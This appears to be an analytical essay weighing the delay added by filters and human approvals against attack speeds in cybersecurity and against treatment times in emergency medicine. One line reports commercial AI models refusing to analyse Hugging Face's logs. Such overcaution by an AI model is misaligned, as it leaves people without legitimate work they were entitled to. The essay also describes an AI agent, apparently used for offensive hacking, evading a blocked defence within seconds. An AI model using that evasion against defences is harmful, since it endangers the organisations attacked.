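Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they control to another on the same network. Defenders care about it because cutting off one machine is much easier than searching a whole network. CrowdStrike, an American security company, introduced the measure in 2018 and reported an average of 1 hour 58 minutes. In 2025 criminal groups took 29 minutes on average and 27 seconds at the fastest, according to CrowdStrike (2026). In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within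 four minutes of breaking in.

Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure. George Kurtz, its chief executive, told a conference in September 2026 that even the 27-second case was "human speed with better tools" and that "breakout time is over". Michael Sentonas, its president, said there was "no gap left to measure".

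CrowdStrike is also giving up its 1-10-60 rule, under which a team should detect an intrusion in 1 minute, investigate it in 10 and remove it in 60. If a team took the full hour now, the intruder would usually have reached a second machine. The company's executives are still debating what should replace breakout time.

Sentonas's remark goes further than his company's figures, since an average breakout time of 29 minutes is still a gap. CrowdStrike also sells software that responds automatically, so it benefits if customers think people are too slow. But a defender who watched only breakout time would miss an intruder who found valuable data on the first machine and stole it without breaking out.

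### Attacks by AI agents

A safeguard's delay could instead be measured by the number of commands an attacker issues during it. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At that rate, an agent would issue about 50 commands during a two-minute approval.

In July 2026 an AI agent completed a full attack in 12 minutes 42 seconds on a honeypot, a decoy system that Amazon runs to study intruders. Amazon's head of security said the honeypot recorded 94 events with no syntax errors, and that the agent could respond in under half a second. Events averaged one every 8 seconds, well below Meyers's rate but still too fast for a person to read and judge each step.

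AI agents also adapt quickly when a defence blocks them. CrowdStrike traced one attacker who used Claude Code against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. When one organisation's defences blocked the agent's first attempt, the agent changed its method within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from the server that manages the network's accounts.

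Security vendors supply most of these figures. They sell protection against the attacks they describe, and their investigators mostly see organisations that bought a product or called for help.

YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports similar results from a government test with a very small sample, in which the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tried out ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. ARTEX took over a server running a two-month-old version of GitLab, a program for storing source code, in about 35 minutes and at a cost of about €2. The researchers began timing only once they knew the exact version number, which the tool had struggled to find, so a complete attack would take longer. ARTEX took about a minute to break into a training website with deliberate flaws.

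Larger attacks still take hours. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that in its fastest cases attackers went from break-in to data theft in 72 minutes. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Unit 42 also investigated an attacker whose AI agents helped breach a company's network in under 10 hours. That work would normally take weeks, but 10 hours still leaves time for many human decisions if someone notices the intrusion early.

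### Hand-offs in seconds, stays of weeks

Many criminals divide the work, with one group breaking in and passing its access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident response business, Mandiant, gives a median of 22 seconds for this hand-off in 2025, down from more than 8 hours in 2022. Yet the median dwell time, from break-in to detection, rose from 11 to 14 days.

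The same attack can have a 22-second hand-off and a 14-day dwell time. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the hand-off needs no negotiation. That software might connect to the second group after 22 seconds, and the group might then spend two weeks finding the victim's backups before encrypting everything and revealing itself.

The two medians also cover different cases. The hand-off median includes only attacks in which one group hands off to another, while the median dwell time also includes espionage, in which intruders try to stay hidden. The median dwell time was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean IT workers who had infiltrated companies.

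The short hand-off mainly makes minor alerts more urgent. In 2022 a team that found routine malware typically had hours before a second, more dangerous group arrived. Kutscher now advises teams to treat such an alert as a sign that the second group is about to act.

The long dwell time shows that many defenders lose most of their time before they know about the intrusion. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Waiting two minutes for approval would lengthen a 14-day intrusion by about 0.01 per cent.

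### The attack on a Dutch institute

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into its helpdesk system through two previously unreported flaws. The institute said the attackers gained full control of the system "in seconds" because they used AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*).

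The institute's own response team, DIVD CSIRT, opened a case the next day under the title "When, not if...". On its case page, DIVD CSIRT describes "an attack involving AI agents". The institute also published how long each stage of its response took, which makes it possible to set a defender's clock beside the attackers':

| Attacker's step | Time | Defender's step | Time at DIVD |
|---|---|---|---|
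| Take full control of the first machine | Seconds (DIVD) | Detect the attack | 19 minutes |
| Move to a second machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest (CrowdStrike) | Make a first response | 19 hours more |
| Complete an attack on a decoy | 12 minutes 42 seconds (Amazon) | Contain the attack | 9 hours more |

The attackers' times come from different attacks, so the rows do not describe a single incident. Even so, detection would have been fast enough against an average breakout. The full response took 28 hours 19 minutes, nearly all of it after the alert.

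A forensic report by Merlon Security, which YAC News summarises, explains part of the gap. The intruder broke in at 19.27 UTC and the institute's monitoring raised an alert at 19.43. A volunteer first looked at the alert at 03.04, more than seven hours later. The team then spent about another eleven and a half hours working out a plan, and had to gather in person to carry it out.

The seven hours count as a safeguard's delay if the monitoring software could have disconnected the helpdesk server but had to wait for a person to confirm. If the software could only raise an alert, there was no confirmation step to remove, and the institute needed either someone on call or different software.

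The institute had already divided its network into segments, and it credits these and its response team with stopping the attackers from going deeper. The attackers still copied data, including volunteers' e-mail addresses.

SANS asks security teams whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. DIVD was attacked on a Monday evening, and its volunteers were not required to be awake. A company that wants one person on watch at all times has to cover 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

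### What a filter or an approval would add

The table compares a 25 ms filter, the median at Uber, and a two-minute approval with the times above.

| Period | Length | Filter as a share | Approval as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVD's whole response | 28 h 19 min | 0.00002% | 0.12% |
| Average breakout | 29 min | 0.001% | 7% |
| Attack on Amazon's honeypot | 12 min 42 s | 0.003% | 16% |
| Fastest breakout | 27 s | 0.09% | 444% |

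One pass through the filter takes too little time to matter in any row. But if a guard model had to approve each step of a defending agent's work, and each check took 0.6 seconds, as in *StepGuard*, 45 checks would take up the whole 27 seconds.

A two-minute approval is short compared with the average breakout time but far too slow for the fastest breakout. Even the 8 seconds that Yan's volunteers typically needed would take up 30 per cent of a 27-second breakout.

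But removing the approval would protect a machine only if the alert came in time. At DIVD, an intruder with a 27-second breakout would have reached a second machine more than 18 minutes before the institute detected anything. When detection is that slow, faster approval cannot keep the quickest intruders from reaching a second machine, though it may still limit what they do next.

Refusals can cost a team more than any of these checks, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not analyse its logs.

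### Automatic containment

Software can also act on its own alarm. Containment means cutting an intruder off from the rest of the network, and automatic containment does this without waiting for a person. How much harm a mistake causes depends on the action and on how easily someone can reverse it:

| Action | How to reverse it | What the reversal does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a machine from the network | Reconnect it | Work that people could not do in the meantime |
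| Disable an account or end its sessions | Enable it and sign in again | The user's lost time |
| Block an internet address | Remove the block | Messages and orders that did not arrive |
| Replace a password or key | Give the new one to every program that needs it | Jobs that failed before the programs had it |
| Shut down a server | Restart it | Unsaved data, and evidence held in memory |
| Delete a file | Restore it from a backup | Anything written since the backup |

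A change that is easy to reverse can still have permanent effects. *Incident bij Albert Heijn en aanval op Franse koelingen* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers remotely switched the refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to defrost. Staff could switch the refrigerators back, but the shops had to throw away fresh food. A defensive program that disconnected the wrong control system could do similar damage.

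Several products already act against threats without waiting for human approval. Antivirus programs have quarantined suspicious files for decades. Microsoft's Defender XDR can disconnect a machine or disable an account when it detects an attack in progress, and Microsoft has advertised that it disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average. That would be fast enough to stop an average breakout but not the fastest, because the software needs to gather evidence before it acts.

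Darktrace, a British security company, sells a similar product that customers can run in a "watch mode", which raises alarms but leaves the response to people. Darktrace's *Defend What You Trust* quotes a customer whose employee typed a password into a malicious site while the product was in this mode. The customer says the product would have stopped the attack if automatic response had been on. This is weak evidence, because it is a vendor's success story and the response was never tested. A buyer could get better evidence from a trial in watch mode by counting how often the software would have disconnected something and how often that would have been a mistake.

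Vendors advertise speed more readily than error rates, and the average time to disrupt an attack does not measure how many harmless accounts the software disabled. Past mistakes show how bad an error can be, but not how common errors are. In April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified an essential Windows file as a virus and quarantined it, causing many computers to restart repeatedly. In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft Defender deleted program shortcuts from users' computers, and Microsoft's script could rebuild only some of them.

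### When to act without approval

The break-even rule shows how accurate an alarm has to be. If an approver would recognise every false alarm, acting at once is better than waiting when:

*p* × *B* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Here *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *B* is the chance that the intruder breaks out during the wait, *H* is the harm from a breakout and *W* is the harm from disconnecting the wrong machine.

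Suppose a breakout costs $100,000, wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $50 in lost work, and wrongly disconnecting a server that takes customers' orders costs $50,000. If breakout times follow an exponential distribution with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, the intruder has a 6.7 per cent chance of breaking out during a two-minute wait and an 87 per cent chance during an hour's wait.

| Wait for approval | Share of laptop alarms that must be real | Share of server alarms that must be real |
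|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.7% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 0.06% | 36% |

The costs are invented, but the gap between the two machines would remain even if they changed a lot. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, and its software wrongly disconnects one of them each day while stopping five real attacks a year. Only 1.4 per cent of its alarms would then be real. Automatic disconnection would still be worthwhile for the laptops, even if an approver would always answer in two minutes. The same alarm would be far too inaccurate to justify disconnecting the server automatically.

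The rule also implies that a company could reasonably let the software act on weaker evidence at night, when nobody would answer for an hour, than during the day. Approval fatigue is another reason to accept weaker evidence, since a tired approver catches few false alarms.

### The outage of July 2024

The most expensive failure of a defensive program so far occurred on 19 July 2024 at 04.09 UTC, when CrowdStrike sent a routine update of detection rules to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

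CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it happened. The rules were of a type that could compare up to 21 pieces of information about a program's behaviour, but the part of Falcon that collected this information supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the twenty-first, so Falcon never tried to read it. The new rules required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list, in memory it was not allowed to access. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

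CrowdStrike checked new rules with a program called the Content Validator. It passed the faulty file because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. The company's earlier tests missed the mismatch too, because they used rules that accepted anything in the last field.

CrowdStrike had two ways to update Falcon. It released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. It sent detection rules to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attack techniques. CrowdStrike sent the July rules the second way, without the staged release that would have limited the damage.

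If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in a hundred and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 per cent would have received protection against one set of attack techniques an hour later. Testing the file on a single ordinary Windows computer would very probably have revealed the fault in minutes.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that were already crashing could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations to come back online. The company later added a check on the number of values, widened its tests, began releasing rules in stages, and let customers control when they receive them.

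CrowdStrike's update is a fair test of the idea that defensive software should act first and check later, although no AI agent was involved and the company was not responding to an attack in progress. Automatic containment usually affects a few machines at a time, but one faulty rule in a product installed on every machine can disconnect all of them.

Containment by people can also be disruptive. On 11 October 2026 the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize took several systems offline as a precaution after a security incident. Lahousse reports that the website, app and customer service line of the group's Dutch chain, Albert Heijn, were still down on 16 October, and *Security-incident en cyberaanval kwellen supermarkten* (Monterie, 2026) describes continuing problems with its network and deliveries. The precaution may have prevented something worse, and the incident itself may have caused some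 of the disruption. Still, the risk of such disruption gives managers a reason to hesitate before switching off systems that keep shops stocked.

### The argument for autonomous defence

Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense: It's Time to Take AI Off the Leash* that AI acting on its own lets defenders find and repair problems at machine speed. Many security staff seem to agree. In a survey reported in *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), 91 per cent of respondents planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. That article is sponsored content, and "more autonomy" could mean anything from sorting alerts to shutting down servers.

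Cyber defenders need to act faster. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said in November 2026 that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used tools like ARTEX against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, writes that an intrusion which reaches data theft in minutes "leaves no time for a human-only response".

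Zorz's wording allows for a response in which software disconnects a laptop but a person decides whether to disconnect the order server. The case for automating the server decision is much weaker. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, says that deciding to take a production system offline can take an hour. People probably spend much of that hour finding out who depends on the system and who may switch it off. Tim Burke, who runs a technology consultancy, told Muncaster that organisations should settle in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. That would shorten the hour while still leaving the decision to a person.

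Attackers can also exploit an automatic defence. If they learn what triggers a disconnection, they can imitate an intrusion on a hospital's most important machines so that the hospital's own software takes those machines offline. Agents could do this on many machines at once, and the defence would respond as quickly as it does to a real intrusion. A person who saw forty alarms in one minute might suspect a trick, but under pressure they might also approve all forty disconnections.

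Other measures are meant to give defenders more time rather than make them faster. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, reports that CISA considers many of its longstanding recommendations still critical against attackers who use AI. They include patching, limiting each account's access and dividing the network into segments, as DIVD had done. Roth goes further, proposing "defensive minimalism", in which an organisation removes everything that attackers can reach and its staff do not need for their jobs. None of these measures requires anyone to decide quickly during an attack, though they take money and months of work.

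The agents' speed also makes them easier to notice. Britain's cybersecurity agency says that current tools give up stealth for speed, and an account that normally issues a few dozen commands an hour will stand out if it issues 25 in a minute. Legitimate scripts can be just as fast, so an alarm based on speed alone would need a list of exceptions. Attackers could also slow their agents down, but that would give defenders back some of their time.

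Some attackers have also kept a human approval step. In a campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, the attackers' AI spent one to four hours at a time finding and testing weaknesses, and a person then reviewed the results for 2 to 10 minutes, according to the blog post *Attack window compression* (2025). The review took at most about a seventh of the total time, and the attackers evidently thought its value justified the delay.

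## Medical triage

The attackers in Anthropic's report lost little by letting their AI wait up to ten minutes for a person. A patient whose heart has stopped would probably die during such a wait, while one with a sore throat can safely wait for hours. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. It takes place during emergency calls, at disaster scenes, at the front desks of emergency departments and, more recently, in software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke. These settings differ greatly in how much time is available and how much harm each minute of delay does.

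### The cardiac arrest call

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher who answers the emergency call is often the first trained person who can help. The dispatcher gets the address, asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally, recognises the cardiac arrest and sends an ambulance. The dispatcher then talks the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing hard on the chest to keep some blood moving. An ambulance can set off while the questions continue, but the dispatcher can't start the CPR instructions until he or she suspects an arrest.

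The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets minimum standards for emergency calls about cardiac arrest. The dispatcher should recognise the arrest within 90 seconds, and the caller should give the first chest compression within 150 seconds. Laerdal's *RA T-CPR QI Toolkit* (2024), a training guide for call centres, allows 30 seconds to get the address.

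Real calls often take longer. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* (Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues, 2021) covers recordings of 936 cardiac arrest calls from 2018. Dispatchers took a median of 113 seconds to recognise an arrest, and the first compression under their guidance came after 240 seconds. Part of that gap arose because callers often struggled to get the patient into position.

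According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cells begin to suffer damage within 60 to 90 seconds of the circulation stopping, and permanent brain damage speeds up after about four minutes without CPR. The Swedish times start when the dispatcher answers, so the patients had been without circulation for longer than the recorded times.

*Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* gives the usual estimates of how delayed treatment affects survival after cardiac arrest. The chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without CPR or defibrillation, an electric shock that can restore a normal heartbeat. With immediate CPR, it falls by 3 to 4 per cent a minute.

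*Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of delay in 3,723 Dutch patients. All had a witnessed cardiac arrest and a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can stop. Each extra minute before the first shock cut the probability of survival by 6 per cent of its value. This is between the two usual estimates, which makes sense because 84 per cent of the patients received CPR before the ambulance arrived.

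Byrsell and colleagues estimated that 73 more patients in their sample would have survived if everyone who could have received compressions had received them within 90 seconds. The estimate is uncertain because only about 30 patients received compressions that quickly, six of whom survived. It also assumes that the other patients would have survived at the same rate if they had received compressions as early.

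### Alerts to dispatchers in Copenhagen

Dispatchers also miss some cardiac arrests. In 2016 they recognised 71 per cent in Copenhagen, 83 per cent in Stockholm and 96 per cent in Oslo, according to *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia*.

Researchers in Copenhagen built a program that turns the speech in emergency calls into text and estimates every second how likely a cardiac arrest is. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes their first test, on old recordings of 108,607 calls. The program found about 84 per cent of the arrests.

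*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later randomised trial of the program on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Whenever the program suspected a cardiac arrest, the computer decided at random whether to show the dispatcher an alert. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests.

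| Result | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The program was right more quickly than the dispatchers, but showing them its alerts changed almost nothing.

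Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the cardiac arrest an average of 20 seconds later. Those whose alerts were suppressed recognised it 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared, so most of the 20 seconds was probably the normal conversation with the caller rather than time spent confirming the alert. Dispatchers seem to have kept asking questions until they had made up their own minds.

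The dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts. Of the alerts assigned to be shown, 82 per cent were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the program also gave no explanation that might have helped a dispatcher tell a good alert from a bad one. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

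If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests across all the calls the program analysed, and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens. That is 28 extra emergency journeys for each additional arrest recognised, or about three a day in a city region of 1.8 million people. Total ambulance dispatches would have risen by 2.7 per cent. Copenhagen might have enough ambulances to handle this increase, but in a region with only two, each false alarm could delay help for another patient.

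Giving CPR to someone who doesn't need it does less damage than sending a second ambulance unnecessarily. The American Heart Association cites research in which only 1 in 50 adults who received compressions without being in cardiac arrest were injured, and none of the injuries affected internal organs. There is therefore a stronger case for skipping confirmation before telling a caller to start CPR than before sending a second ambulance.

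The program's servers were also too small for the workload, which kept it from helping because it processed only 75 per cent of the calls. Nobody could have received an alert about the other quarter, however quickly alerts were checked.

### Automated stroke alerts

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. If the clot is in one of the large arteries, doctors can often perform a thrombectomy, in which they thread a thin tube through an artery, usually from the groin, and pull the clot out. Before that, the patient has to reach a hospital that performs the procedure and have a scan of the blood vessels. A doctor then has to read the scan, and a specialist team has to gather and prepare the patient.

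The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical untreated stroke of this kind destroys 1.9 million nerve cells a minute, out of about 22 billion in the forebrain. The rate varies widely between patients. A 2016 analysis of five thrombectomy trials by Saver and colleagues gives a more useful figure for comparing delays. For every 1,000 patients whose blood flow doctors restored, treatment 15 minutes sooner after arrival left about 25 more able to live independently three months later.

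Hospitals therefore closely track how long stroke patients wait for treatment. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the target as less than 90 minutes from arrival to the start of clot removal.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI could shorten this time. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched on software from Viz.ai one after another, in a largely random order. The software examined each scan for a blocked large artery and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones. The team could then view the images and message each other in the same app. Sending and analysing the scan took less than five minutes on average.

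The trial included 243 patients. The median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy was 100 minutes before hospitals began using the alerts and 88 minutes after. Allowing for differences between hospitals and patients, the researchers estimated the reduction at 11.2 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.2 to 18.2. The time to treatment with a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors can give without knowing whether a large artery is blocked, did not change significantly.

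The trial did not show that patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42 per cent of those treated with the alerts in place were independent, against 32 per cent of the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. If Saver's estimate holds, saving 11.2 minutes would help about 19 patients in 1,000, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. The death rate fell from 31 to 13 per cent, much more than 11 minutes could plausibly explain, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it.

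Some of the 11 minutes may have come from the messaging rather than the AI, because the app let everyone prepare at once instead of waiting for a chain of phone calls. Staff may also have worked faster because colleagues could see how long they took.

### Three safeguards, two emergencies

Suppose a hospital adds a 50 ms filter to its stroke alerts and has a clinician spend 10 seconds confirming each one before the team receives it. Either safeguard may sometimes withhold a correct alert, and the patient then loses the full 11.2 minutes the alert would have saved. Suppose an ambulance service adds the same safeguards to its cardiac arrest alerts. A patient whose alert is withheld loses 20 seconds, the time the Copenhagen program could have saved if dispatchers had acted on its alerts at once.

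The table compares these delays with the 88 minutes from arrival to thrombectomy in Houston and the 240 seconds from call to first compression in Sweden. For strokes, it uses Saver's estimate of lost independence. For cardiac arrests, it uses the 6 per cent fall per minute that Stieglis and colleagues found and the 50 per cent survival rate among their patients. It also assumes that the delay postpones the first shock by the same amount.

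| Safeguard | Share of stroke time | Patients delayed per lost independence | Share of cardiac arrest time | Patients delayed per extra death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms filter | 0.001% | 720,000 | 0.02% | 39,000 |
| 10-second confirmation | 0.2% | 3,600 | 4% | 195 |
| Withheld alert | 13% | 54 | 8% | 98 |

These figures are rough because they apply trial and registry averages to delays far shorter than anyone has studied. The Dutch patients also had a better chance of survival than most, since many arrests have no witness or involve a rhythm that a shock can't correct. The figures also compare different harms, loss of independence and death. Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough to show that a ten-second delay matters far more in the cardiac arrest call.

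The filter's running time hardly matters in either emergency, but its mistakes might. In the stroke pathway, a withheld alert causes as much delay as 67 ten-second confirmations. A filter that wrongly withheld more than about 1 alert in 67 would therefore delay stroke patients more, on average, than a clinician who confirmed every alert correctly.

In a cardiac arrest, withholding an alert can lose much more than 20 seconds. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers missed 22 of the 318 arrests even with the alert on their screens. If a safeguard withheld an alert that a dispatcher would have followed, the patient might receive no CPR until the ambulance came. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (Cho and Sohn, 2026) estimates from a Korean registry of 80,784 arrests that bystander CPR let about 5 more patients in 100 survive with good brain function.

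The ten seconds a clinician takes to confirm an alert may also be useful. Rejecting most of Copenhagen's false alerts would have made the rest more believable, and dispatchers might then have acted on them.

### Transport, scanning and teams

Even with the alerts, a typical Houston patient waited 72 minutes from the start of the first scan to the start of thrombectomy. The software took less than five of those minutes. Doctors then had to review the images themselves, since nobody starts a thrombectomy based on an alert alone. The trial did not time this review separately, but moving the patient, preparing the room and bringing in the team probably took most of the remaining time.

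Patients had lost even more time before they reached the hospital. A median of 132 minutes passed between when they were last seen well and when they arrived. That includes the time people took to notice the stroke and call for help, so a faster ambulance could recover only part of it.

Transfers also cause long delays, because many hospitals can scan a stroke patient but can't remove the clot. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a study by Field and colleagues of 262 patients in a network that introduced the same software. Transfer times from smaller hospitals fell by 37 minutes, and the time from arrival to thrombectomy at the main centre fell by 15 minutes. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed. A 10-second confirmation would offset less than half a per cent of the 37-minute reduction.

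If the only person who may confirm an alert is busy with another patient, however, confirmation can be delayed by ten minutes, even though reading the alert takes only ten seconds. That delay would use up most of the 11.2 minutes the alert had saved.

### Sorting casualties at a disaster

After a train crash or an explosion, the first rescuers may face dozens of injured people. Many American services use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a Californian hospital and fire department developed in the 1980s. It gives the rescuer less than a minute for each casualty:

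1. Direct everyone who can walk to a separate area, as "minor".
2. Check the breathing of each remaining casualty. If there is none, open the airway. A casualty who then breathes is "immediate", and one who doesn't is "deceased".
3. Mark anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute as "immediate".
4. Check the circulation, by feeling for a pulse at the wrist or seeing how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip. Poor circulation also means "immediate".
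5. Ask the casualty to follow a simple command. Those who can't are "immediate", and the rest are "delayed".

During triage, the rescuer stops only for quick treatments such as opening an airway or controlling heavy bleeding. Each delay lengthens the wait for the patients not yet assessed, and someone bleeding from a major artery can die within minutes.

Suppose one rescuer has to sort 40 casualties and spends 30 seconds on each, for a total of 20 minutes. If an AI system suggested each category and the rescuer took another 10 seconds to confirm it, sorting would take 26 minutes 40 seconds. A 50 ms filter on each suggestion would add two seconds in total. To be worth using, the AI system would have to save the rescuer more than 10 seconds per casualty, and START is already so simple that there is little time to save.

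Sorting is also only the first delay. If there are 12 "immediate" casualties and four ambulances, most of the casualties will wait for transport however quickly the rescuer sorts them.

### The emergency department's front desk

In an emergency department, a nurse asks patients why they have come, measures vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and assigns a level of urgency. The most common scale in the United States is the five-level Emergency Severity Index (ESI). ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) explains that staff see patients at the two most urgent levels within minutes. The nurse sorts the others by how many tests and treatments they seem likely to need.

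The Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, sets a target waiting time for each level of urgency. A doctor should see "immediate" patients at once, "very urgent" ones within 10 minutes, "urgent" ones within an hour, "standard" ones within two hours and "non-urgent" ones within four.

Under these targets, a very urgent patient whom the AI rates as merely urgent could wait 50 minutes past the correct target while staff still meet the target for the assigned level. Three hundred ten-second confirmations also take 50 minutes. If no queue forms at the desk, a nurse who corrects more than one such error in 300 patients therefore saves more waiting than the checks add, and the patients who wait less are sicker.

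For most people in the waiting room, the long delay comes after triage. In a 2022 study of English hospitals, Jones and colleagues estimated that there was one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours after arrival. Those patients were waiting for beds and staff. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues write in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026) that demand for emergency care also exceeds supply in the United States.

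AI can still shorten the first part of the wait. The medical AI company iatroX summarises an NEJM AI study that covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments. After the departments introduced software that advised nurses on urgency, the median time from arrival to a treatment area fell from 12 to 8 minutes. The share of critically ill patients identified at triage rose from 78.8 to 83.1 per cent. Nurses still made the decisions, so the departments became faster with a human check in place.

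A trial in Istanbul reported far larger benefits. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults to AI-supported triage, the ESI or the Manchester system. Compared with the Manchester group, patients in the AI group had 61 per cent lower odds of dying in the department and fewer than half as many complications. Better sorting alone seems unlikely to prevent that many deaths, so another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the result. There is little else to compare it with, since the review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found only six studies from 2020 to 2025.

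### Language models that rate urgency

Whether a clinician's review is worth the time depends on how often the AI is wrong. Under-triage (rating a case as less urgent than it is) can leave a patient untreated, while over-triage (rating it as more urgent) takes staff and beds from other patients. American trauma systems have traditionally aimed to keep under-triage below 5 per cent and accepted over-triage of 25 to 35 per cent to do so.

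In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health rated 51.6 per cent of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 64.8 per cent of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were.

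The first figure received wide attention, but it comes from only four cases, each describing either an asthma attack or a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, the system made no such error in 128 answers. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

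In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original versions of the cases to six other leading models. The models under-triaged the same four emergencies 17 per cent of the time under the original instructions, which required them to choose one of four letters and forbade them to ask questions, and 50 per cent of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. In every free-text error, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which was scored as too slow. Many answers also told patients to check something and go to hospital if it was abnormal, as a nurse on the phone might.

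The researchers conclude that a single headline rate means little unless readers know the format of the test. I think that is enough for assessing a chatbot, but a patient with severe asthma who waits until the afternoon for an appointment may still come to harm.

The same study by Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For a patient who described thinking about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results. The banner takes no noticeable time to display, so its only weakness was accuracy.

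Newer models did better on other cases, but all of them made some dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. The test included 50 answers from each model to high-risk questions. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives ranges for older and more specialised tools.

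| System | Rated too low | Rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5, breathing problems | 4.7% (high-risk: 8%) | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, breathing problems | 9.3% (high-risk: 16%) | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 13.3% (high-risk: 22%) | 7.3% |
| AI tools in primary care | 2% to 17.2% | 8% to 29% |

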